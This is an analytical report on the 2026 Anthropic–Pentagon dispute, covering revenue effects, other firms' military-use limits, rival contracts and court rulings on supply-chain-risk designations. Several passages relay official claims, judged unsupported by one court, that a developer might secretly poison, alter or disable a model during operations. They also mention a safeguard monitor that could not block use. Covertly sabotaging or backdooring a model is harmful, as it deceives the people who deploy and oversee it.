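Meanwhile, Anthropic's run rate (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May, according to company figures relayed by Particle News. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.7% of the run rate in February and 0.2% in May. At that pace, growth elsewhere would have offset the loss of the whole agreement in less than a day.

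Even with growth on this scale, the ban may have hurt Anthropic, which might have grown faster without it. But Particle News also reported that demand was straining the company's supply of computing power. If Anthropic was turning work away in the spring, it would have recovered some of the lost revenue by selling the freed capacity to other buyers.

Anthropic was more cautious in its later IPO prospectus than in its forecast, warning that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the ban and the designation, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Companies list every plausible risk in such documents, so the warning doesn't establish that a large loss had occurred. Adevărul reports that the company still speaks of billions in missed business, but no court has confirmed the sum.

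Investors still backed Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it floated on 19 November, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. Its shares closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. By the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply-chain risk, they had fallen to around $88. Some commentators blamed him, but the price had already dropped from a high of $115.10 on the first day, so the timing is weak evidence that he caused the fall.

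### The price of refusing and the price of being punished

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Anthropic wrote in its appeal that it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors. The losses from refusing are those a company suffers when the customer only switches suppliers. Most of the measures against Anthropic went further, so the table sorts its reported losses by whether they would have occurred if the Pentagon had simply bought elsewhere.

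| Loss to Anthropic | Reported size | Would refusal alone have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement of July 2025 | Up to $200 million over two years | Probably |
| Sales to defence contractors and similar clients | 50% to 100% of this revenue, by the company's forecast | In part |
| Contracts with civilian agencies | Some part of the under 1% of revenue that comes from government agencies | No |
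| The partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | Part of a contract worth millions of dollars a year | No |
| Worried business customers | Inquiries from more than 100 companies | Mostly no |

The second row is mixed because of Hegseth's order of 9 January. Its any-lawful-use clause would have kept Claude out of the AI services that contractors sell to the Pentagon, even if he had never called Anthropic a risk. The clause would not have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude in its civilian business, but the boycott of 27 February did, at least on paper.

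According to the prospectus, government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which would be under $470 million even if annual revenue were $47 billion. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, those contracts could account for less than a quarter of the forecast loss. The rest would have to come from contractors and ordinary businesses, most of which would have had no reason to leave over a contract term that didn't affect them. The prospectus appeared months after the ban, so the government's share may once have been higher, but only a share several times higher would change the conclusion.

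By this reckoning, refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic little, but the punishment could have cost it a lot. The full set of measures lasted only 27 days, until Judge Lin suspended the government-wide ban, the boycott and one of two parallel designations on 26 March. Her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The other designation stayed in force when the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it in April, describing the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic's actual losses since then reflect a partial punishment, not the one in its forecast, which the courts have so far prevented.

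Any sales Anthropic lost in June can't safely be attributed to its dispute with the Pentagon. That month the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models worldwide, and the company switched them off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The prospectus lists these restrictions, along with the ban, as something that could hurt the business.

Separating the effects of Anthropic's refusal from the effects of making it public depends on what would have happened if the company had refused quietly. The government told the California court that it would have considered Anthropic the same risk if the company had said nothing publicly. Judge Lin did not believe this. The restrictions had stood for two years without anyone calling them a danger, and the first threat of a designation came after newspapers had reported the dispute. She also understood the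 government to have conceded that Anthropic could not have avoided designation by accepting the clause on 27 February, because officials now claimed to fear that the company would secretly alter its models whatever it had signed. The appeals court, ruling on the other designation, rejected the claim of retaliation.

If the government is right, any company should expect the same punishment for refusing the clause and weigh that in its decision, but if Judge Lin is right, a company that keeps its limits and stays quiet might lose only the contract. Anthropic both refused the clause and spoke out, so its case alone can't show which explanation is correct. Politics may also have affected how Anthropic was treated, and could affect another company less or more. Trump received Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had finished removing Claude, according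 to TVN24.

Another developer considering a refusal has to estimate its chance of being punished as Anthropic was. Suppose that refusing would lose it a contract worth $100 million a year, and that the punishment would cost it $2 billion. If the chance of punishment is one in 20, the expected cost is $100 million, the same as losing a year of the contract. If the chance is one in four, the expected cost is five times that. The designation can therefore discourage other companies from setting limits even if the government rarely uses it again.

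The danger is greatest for companies doing less well than Anthropic, whose revenue more than tripled at the height of the dispute. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors might have lost most of its customers in the 27 days before a judge intervened.

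## How long companies' limits on military use have lasted

Google, OpenAI and Meta gave up broad limits on military work before the US government had punished any AI company for keeping one, so their records show how long a limit can last under ordinary commercial and political pressure. Microsoft's case shows what happens when a company enforces a limit against an intelligence agency that already uses its services.

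### Limits set and dropped

Google announced its best-known limit on military use on 7 June 2018 (Kelleher, 2018). In its principles, it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge lasted until 4 February 2025, when Google announced new principles (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). *Responsible AI*, Google's post explaining the change, replaced the list of forbidden applications with three broad commitments.

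OpenAI's terms of service ruled out "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, a ban mentioned in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models barred military use until November 2024, when the company opened them to US defence work. Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, so its ban lasted at most 21 months.

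| Company and limit | Set | Dropped or narrowed | Duration | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no renewal of its Project Maven contract | 1 June 2018 (contract ended March 2019) | Broad Pentagon AI contract signed in July 2025 | Over six years after the old contract ended | No formal reversal |
| Google: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | 7 June 2018 | 4 February 2025 | Almost six years and eight months | Global competition; democracies should lead in AI |
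| OpenAI: no military use | Before 2024 | January 2024 | Unclear | Later cited adversaries' use of AI |
| Meta: no military use of Llama | 2023 at the earliest | November 2024 | At most 21 months | US national security |
| Microsoft: no mass surveillance of civilians | Over 20 years ago, by its own account | Still in force | Over 20 years | Not applicable |

Anthropic's two remaining bans are also still in force, so three of these five companies have dropped a major limit. If the five were a random sample of independent cases, the true share of companies that drop their limits could be from about 15% to 95%. But the cases are not independent. OpenAI, Meta and Google changed their rules within 13 months of each other, and may have been copying one another or reacting to the same events.

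The sample also leaves out limits that no customer challenged, because these rarely make the news. Nobody knows how long the surviving limits will last, so an average of only the failed ones would make limits look shorter-lived than they are.

OpenAI and Meta used to ban all military use, whereas Microsoft and Anthropic forbid particular uses. A narrow limit costs a company less revenue because it can still sell the military almost everything else. OpenAI has since partly replaced its ban with narrow limits of its own.

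### Who took over Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to label people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google joined late that year. After reporters revealed its role in March 2018, thousands of employees protested, and on 1 June the company told staff that it would not renew its 18-month contract, according to The Intercept (2018). The contract ran until March 2019, so the Pentagon had nine months to find a replacement.

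The Pentagon had less to replace when Google left Project Maven than the publicity suggested. ECS Federal had been the project's main support contractor since September 2017 and remained so after Google left, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. The Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

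A senior Google executive wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that the company taking over Maven would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved that company. Google therefore withdrew its engineers and future models from Maven, but not its existing algorithms, and perhaps not its computers.

This arrangement ended about a year later for an unrelated reason. In early 2020, Apple bought the company maintaining the algorithms and stopped its Maven work. Kraus does not name the company, but it was probably Xnor.ai, a Seattle firm whose role in Maven ended after Apple acquired it, according to GeekWire. Militaries that worry about losing suppliers therefore have to plan for takeovers as well as ethics policies.

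Palantir started work on a display platform for Maven in 2018, before Google's contract ended, and by December 2019 it was building AI to analyse drone video, according to The Next Web (2019). Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft started related work in 2019 under a $30 million contract, and Amazon in 2020 under a $20 million contract. Together, these two contracts were worth more than five times Google's $9 million contract. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher, found them in federal records, using the kind of subcontract data he describes in *Easy as PAI* (2021).

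Google's departure may still have delayed the project, and Kraus calls it a major setback. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten civilians in a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, arguing that the military would otherwise have had AI on its drone feeds sooner. Maven played no part in that strike, and nobody can check what it would have detected. More than half of Maven's detections in its early deployments were wrong.

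A replacement can still arrive too late for a particular operation, but any delay to Maven was temporary. In 2022, an American unit using Maven gave Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

From 2022, Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence agency, stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud because it could not store a whole population's calls itself, according to an investigation summarised in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). Microsoft's standard terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians throughout that period. In May 2025 the company reviewed its work for Israel and concluded that it was keeping its commitments.

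The Guardian and two partner outlets published their findings on 6 August. Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report by looking only at its own records, such as accounts and emails, and not at the customer's data. He acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information Microsoft could not access.

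Microsoft hosted the service, so, unlike Anthropic, it could enforce its terms as soon as it decided to. But being able to switch off the service did not help Microsoft notice the breach, which had gone on for about three years.

The unit transferred the calls out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the Guardian's article, and planned to put them on Amazon Web Services, according to AURDIP's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a copy of the newspaper's follow-up report. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about the move. If the report is right, the unit had arranged a substitute about seven weeks before Microsoft's cut-off.

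A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that losing Microsoft's services did not harm operations. Israeli officials had good reason to say this even if it were false, but the early transfer makes it plausible, at least for storage. Less is known about how easily the unit replaced the AI services. Storage is also easier to buy elsewhere than a frontier model, so the case may understate what a state would lose if it had to give up the best model.

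Israel had much less power over Microsoft than the Pentagon had over Anthropic. Israel could take its business elsewhere, but it could not shut an American company out of most of its market. A developer may therefore find it easier to enforce a limit against a foreign agency than against its own government. Berger warns that security agencies may respond to being cut off by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

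### What Anthropic's rivals agreed to in 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) lists eight companies: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up building open-weight models.

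Most of the terms remain secret. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Only OpenAI's documents included an agreement for classified networks. OpenAI has also published part of its contract. The table lists the terms that the companies or the press have disclosed.

| Supplier | Disclosed terms | Do they go beyond existing law? | Who can enforce them? |
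|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", plus clauses on surveillance and weapons | Probably on surveillance, barely on weapons | OpenAI, through its safeguards, its staff and a right to terminate |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Any lawful military use | No such limit disclosed | No role for the company disclosed |
| Google | "Lawful operational use" | No such limit disclosed | No role for the company disclosed |
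| Nvidia | Use consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law | Probably not | Nvidia cannot technically control an open-weight model |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | No such limit disclosed | No role for the company disclosed |

The entry for xAI comes from To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting, and the entry for Nvidia comes from a person who described the deal to the Los Angeles Times. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites another unnamed source, who did not name the company involved but described an agreement that calls for human oversight whenever the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission.

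OpenAI claims the same two red lines as Anthropic, and a third against high-stakes automated decisions. Under its contract, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its model may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause forbids nothing where no rule requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each strike.

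OpenAI adds that the contract fixes today's laws and policies as the standard, so the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by rewriting its directive. The wording OpenAI published only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites the directive by its date, January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", which could mean the policy in force when the model is used.

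OpenAI gets more protection from running its models only in the cloud. It argues that its technology cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre. This rules out using its models in drones that must operate without a link. But when the link works, a model in a data centre could still direct the models that fly the drones, the role in which Claude did best in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

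The surveillance clause is stronger. The first version prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, within existing legal authorities. Soon after the announcement, Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance appeared "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers, a legal practice that Amodei had warned about.

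The new wording still has gaps. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as a qualification. It also applies to "intentional" surveillance, so it may not cover Americans whose data turns up in a search for someone else. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. That excludes them for now but doesn't settle what terms a new agreement would contain.

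The Pentagon seems to have given OpenAI more technical control than it gave Anthropic. OpenAI says it runs and updates the safeguards, and that employees with security clearances monitor the work. The monitor on Anthropic's Claude Gov could not block anything. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon did not object to every arrangement that lets a supplier interfere. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or accepted safeguards because the contract also allowed "all lawful purposes". The secret parts of the agreement may also limit how OpenAI can use its control. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section in a version dated 27 February that The Intercept obtained.

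The Pentagon also tried to reduce trained refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause before signing. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause.

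Emil Michael said in May that guardrails were "negotiable" and that companies had different views on them. His remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that any limit on lawful use is an intolerable veto. They suggest that the Pentagon may accept limits that mostly restate the law, or that a supplier presents as safety engineering.

Anthropic's earlier contract was also close to military work. In July 2025 the company, like OpenAI, Google and xAI, agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", to brief the Pentagon on its models and to take part in simulated crises. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this cooperation casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The contracts mention "autonomous systems", but that term could cover supply vehicles or network-defense software as well as weapons, so the contracts don't show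 that a company had agreed to break its own rules.

### Employees, customers and money

Employees had the most success at Google in 2018. Almost 4,000 of them signed a petition against Maven, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. Some also resigned, though reports differ on whether there were several or dozens. Google gave in within three months of the story breaking.

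Google's Maven contract was worth about $6 million a year, although leaked emails showed that executives hoped it would later bring in $250 million a year. Each of the July 2025 contracts was worth up to $100 million a year, about 17 times as much, so a protest has to do much more damage to outweigh one.

In the last week of April 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. They argued that staff might never learn of harmful uses because the work was secret. The Pentagon announced Google's agreement that Friday. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic and its limits in a 2026 court brief, while their employers were helping to replace Anthropic's models.

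The 2026 letter had fewer signatures than the 2018 petition, but that only partly explains why it failed. In 2018 an unhappy Google researcher could move to another leading AI company that didn't work on Maven. By May 2026 most of Google's main competitors had also agreed to do classified work. A threat to resign is weaker when the obvious alternatives have the same policy, so employees have a reason to want at least one leading company to hold out. Anthropic's refusal may also help it recruit, though none of the companies has published figures that would show this.

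Microsoft employees and investors both pressured the company before it acted against Unit 8200. The employees' campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, wanted Microsoft to end all its ties with the Israeli military, according to JNS. Microsoft cut off some services to that unit and kept the rest of the relationship. The campaign seems to have succeeded where its demand matched a rule the company already had and journalists had supplied evidence of a breach.

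Customers can also make a company tighten its terms. After OpenAI's deal in February, The Decoder reported that users had backed Anthropic and pushed its Claude app above ChatGPT to first place in the App Store. OpenAI then published details of its contract, and within days it had added the stronger surveillance clause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the original deal "definitely rushed". The timing suggests that public anger helped, but OpenAI may also have found faults in wording it had agreed to in a hurry. The app ranking is a poor measure of any revenue OpenAI lost, because the downloads are free.

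All these pressures compete with a growing market. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in one fiscal year for work by nine AI firms. The department's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Kraus. Much of this money will go to hardware makers and to firms that don't build frontier models, but a developer with a broad ban on military use would have to forgo all of it.

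OpenAI and Meta gave up their bans on military use before there was much military business to win, perhaps to be ready when it came. Fortune (2024) described most of the military's work with generative AI in November 2024 as small projects and tests.

### Yielding to rivals or changing their minds

Companies may also have dropped their limits because they came to see the world as more dangerous. In its 2025 post, Google cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI. OpenAI has said that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting AI. Maven proved its value in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the war gave executives a good reason to reconsider a rule from 2018.

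Fear of foreign armies is a good reason for a company to help build weapons, but a weaker reason to drop a pledge against surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped that pledge at the same time as its pledge against weapons. It may have thought the surveillance pledge unnecessary, because it also promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

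Google's 2018 principles already listed whether a technology was "unique or more generally available" as a factor in deciding whether to supply it. A company that applied this test would relax its limits as other suppliers caught up, even if its view of foreign threats never changed. The 2025 version has a similar test, based on whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available technology.

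The timing does not show whether companies dropped their limits because of competitors or foreign threats. OpenAI dropped its ban before Meta and Google dropped theirs, so it wasn't following them, but it may have been responding to Microsoft and Amazon, which had been selling to the military for years. A company that gave in to competitors would probably also cite foreign threats in public, because that sounds better than lost sales. Internal papers from the time could show which reason mattered more. A company's behaviour once the contracts stopped being profitable could also show this, since a company that had really changed its mind about the threat should still want to help.

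## What the law lets a state do to a supplier that refuses

Google, OpenAI and Meta dropped their limits without an order from any court or official. If a developer refuses to do so, the US government has four main tools. From least to most forceful, it can buy from another supplier, write an any-lawful-use clause into its contracts, exclude the developer as a supply-chain risk, or compel it to supply under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The government has used the first three against Anthropic and threatened to use the fourth.

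### Buying elsewhere

Anthropic accepts that the government may buy from another company. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit in May that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, Bloomberg Government reported.

The Constitution limits even this freedom, because an agency may not end a contract merely to punish a contractor for its opinions. But courts give the government more leeway when it acts as a customer, weighing the contractor's free speech against the agency's interest in working efficiently. Judge Lin held that this lenient test did not apply to the measures against Anthropic because the government had used its sovereign power, and added that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway. If Hegseth had let the agreement lapse and said nothing, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

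A state that buys elsewhere loses whatever quality advantage the first supplier had and goes through a disruptive changeover, which took the Pentagon seven months. A state with no good substitute has the same legal right to leave but can't realistically use it.

### A clause in every Pentagon contract

Hegseth's order of 9 January 2026 to put the any-lawful-use clause into every AI contract was part of a memorandum on the Pentagon's AI strategy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

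The memorandum doesn't force anyone to sell, but a developer that refuses the clause will lose the government's business. Anthropic's lawsuits challenged Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designations, but not this memorandum, so the requirement will stay in force even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for.

The clause overrides a developer's usage policy but not the refusals trained into its model. It permits only lawful uses, so Congress, the courts and the Pentagon's own rules set the limits.

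The Pentagon has lost little besides Anthropic by insisting on the clause, since the eight companies that signed agreements in May accepted "lawful operational use". But if every leading developer refused, the Pentagon would have to waive its own rule or use weaker models.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Two statutes let the government exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Hegseth invoked both against Anthropic on 3 March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to actions under each statute go to a different court, so Anthropic had to litigate in both.

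| | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
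| Possible reach | The Pentagon's national-security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, from September 2025. For both designations, Hegseth declared that exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

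Excluding a supplier burdens the state more than buying elsewhere does, because contractors have to remove the product too. It also warns other companies that a dispute over terms could get them excluded. The benefit to the state is that the ban reaches subcontractors, which a decision to stop buying might not.

### Why Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation

Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry would leave the military open to attack through the products it bought. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Emil Michael nevertheless claimed in a memo that Anthropic's terms met the statutory definition because they gave the company an "operational veto".

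Judge Lin disagreed because she read the statute as covering secret acts, whereas Anthropic had written its limits into a contract and defended them in public. She wrote that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The government replied that a company this hostile might secretly "poison" a future model, but she found no evidence to support inferring from open disagreement that the company might commit sabotage.

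The government's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updated models.

Hegseth had also skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the law. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating with the company. The statute also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not name any. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, so Judge Lin suspected that officials had written the reasons to fit a decision already made.

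She also ruled against the government on constitutional grounds. She held that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. She also held that Anthropic, as an American company with substantial federal business, should have had notice and a chance to respond before the punishment began.

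The government's more practical objection was that its ordinary purchasing powers would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor, with its model hidden inside another company's product. Judge Lin answered that existing rules already forbid contractors from giving a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. But those rules exempt commercially available off-the-shelf products, which might include the standard version of Claude. The objection therefore had some merit, although it did not appear in Michael's memo.

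Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin ruled that the company had not proved this. A similar order might therefore survive a legal challenge if a president gave it for reasons unrelated to a company's speech.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, focused on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress meant hostile acts. Katsas found that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

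According to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". This reading covers every developer, because training a model arranges how it behaves. A company manipulates its model in this sense whether it trains it to refuse requests for nerve gas or to write polite emails.

The definition is broad enough to cover even a developer that accepts the any-lawful-use clause, because that developer still trains its models. But meeting the definition is not enough for a supplier to be excluded. Hegseth also had to find that the risk was significant, that removing Claude was necessary and that milder measures would not be enough. The need for these findings is the main protection for other companies, but judges usually defer to officials on national security, and the majority did so here.

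Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not pose a supply-chain risk as the statute defines it. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. If the law applies only to bad actors, it does not cover a limit that a supplier states honestly in its contract, though it might cover a hidden one.

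Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also contends that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe different threats. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, having written "an adversary" in the older statute. But that change affects only who can pose a risk. An American employee with no foreign ties could sabotage a system, so Congress may have broadened the wording to include such people without meaning to cover honest contract terms.

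### Where the two rulings really conflict

The statutory rulings are compatible because "an adversary" and "any person" mean different things. The government told the D.C. Circuit much the same in September, saying that the designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the different wording can't explain the disagreement over free speech. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for what it said, while the appeals court majority rejected that charge in the same dispute.

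The judges also disagreed about whether skipping procedures mattered. Judge Lin held that following the missing steps could have changed the decision to designate Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority called similar failings harmless because earlier notice to Anthropic "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

That is hard to reconcile with another 2026 ruling from the same court, on Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. By Judge Lin's account, the court held that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before the listing and refused to presume that its response would have made no difference. Anthropic, an American company, did not win the same right. Hegseth had declared an urgent national-security interest in acting against Anthropic at once, which might explain the difference, but Michael's email of 4 March, in which he said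 he thought a deal was "very close", makes the urgency harder to believe.

### Which bans are in force

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the government told the court that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need a rehearing, Foretek reported. That argument is in tension with the ruling, which, read literally, covers every company that trains a model.

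The table shows the position on 20 November 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Designation under section 4713 | In force, with Anthropic's petition for a rehearing pending |
| The Pentagon's order to remove Claude from its systems, and its ban on contractors using Claude in Pentagon work | In force under the section 4713 designation |
| Designation under section 3252 | Cancelled by Judge Lin |
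| Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's products | Ruled unlawful retaliation by Judge Lin, who approved a permanent injunction |
| Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful by Judge Lin, after the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
| Any-lawful-use clause in Pentagon AI contracts | In force and not challenged in either case |

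*National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) confirms that Judge Lin entered final judgment and cancelled the section 3252 designation but left the other designation in force. An aircraft maker may therefore use Claude to schedule civilian production, but not to carry out a Pentagon contract. The Treasury may buy Claude again but does not have to.

By 20 November the section 4713 designation had lasted 262 days. The D.C. Circuit left it in place in its *Order* (2026) of 8 April. According to Mondaq, the court accepted that Anthropic was suffering some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its financial losses from the government even if it won. A company challenging such a designation therefore needs enough money to get through the case as well as a good legal argument.

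Samuel Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to do so, but the odds of a rehearing also depend on how many similar petitions it turned down. The conflict with the Hesai ruling is probably the better reason to expect a rehearing, since full courts often step in to keep their own precedents consistent.

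### Compelling a developer to supply

The Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. The government has mostly used the act to speed up the supply of physical goods, such as ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress must periodically renew most of the act's powers.

Hegseth's threat to use the act to obtain Claude without restrictions could have meant several things. He could have ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude Gov on the existing terms, which would have been closest to the act's normal use. He could have demanded the same model without the usage policy. That would have given the Pentagon permission but no new capability, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Or he could have ordered the company to train a new version with fewer refusals, which would have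 required its engineers to make a product it did not sell.

A demand has a weaker legal basis the more it changes the product. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale or orders something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that a rule about what the military does with a product is not a term of sale in the ordinary sense, or that national security overrides it. No court has decided this question for an AI model.

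The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order behind that policy in January 2025. No administration is known to have used the act to make a developer hand over a model or remove its limits.

Compelling a supplier could harm the state more than using any of its other tools. Officials can order a company to deliver, but they can't easily make researchers do their best work or stop them from resigning. The government would need those same researchers for the next model a few months later. Other developers might withhold their best models from the government if selling to the Pentagon once could lead to an order to work for it.

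### Essential and dangerous at once

Hegseth threatened to exclude the supplier and, at the same time, to compel its cooperation. Judge Lin treated this as evidence that he did not really fear sabotage. The two threats do not strictly contradict each other, because a state might depend on a product while distrusting its maker. For example, an army might need shells from the only factory that makes them, even if it suspected the owner of disloyalty.

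The remedies still conflict. If officials believed that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future model, forcing it to build one would have given it both a motive and an opportunity to do so. Hegseth's claim that they had many other vendors is also hard to reconcile with a belief that Claude was essential.

The government declared Claude a danger but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six more months. D.C. Circuit filings show that Anthropic pointed out this contradiction when it asked for an emergency suspension of the designation. The requirement suggests that the Pentagon did not expect sabotage during those six months, which included a war, although withdrawing a risky product gradually can be sensible if removing it suddenly would do more harm.

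Threatening both also has a tactical drawback. Officials have an incentive to make a threat as frightening as possible, but a court may later compare it with their stated reasons. Future officials may therefore say less in public and record more of their justification in the official file, which would make exclusions easier to defend even if the reasons for them were no better.

### Rules for every supplier

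A rule for all developers would do more to settle the matter than another case about one of them. The General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the government, has proposed its own AI contract clause. A clause requiring suppliers to permit any lawful use would extend the Pentagon's demand to civilian work. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes draft rules of this kind, under which suppliers would grant irrevocable rights.

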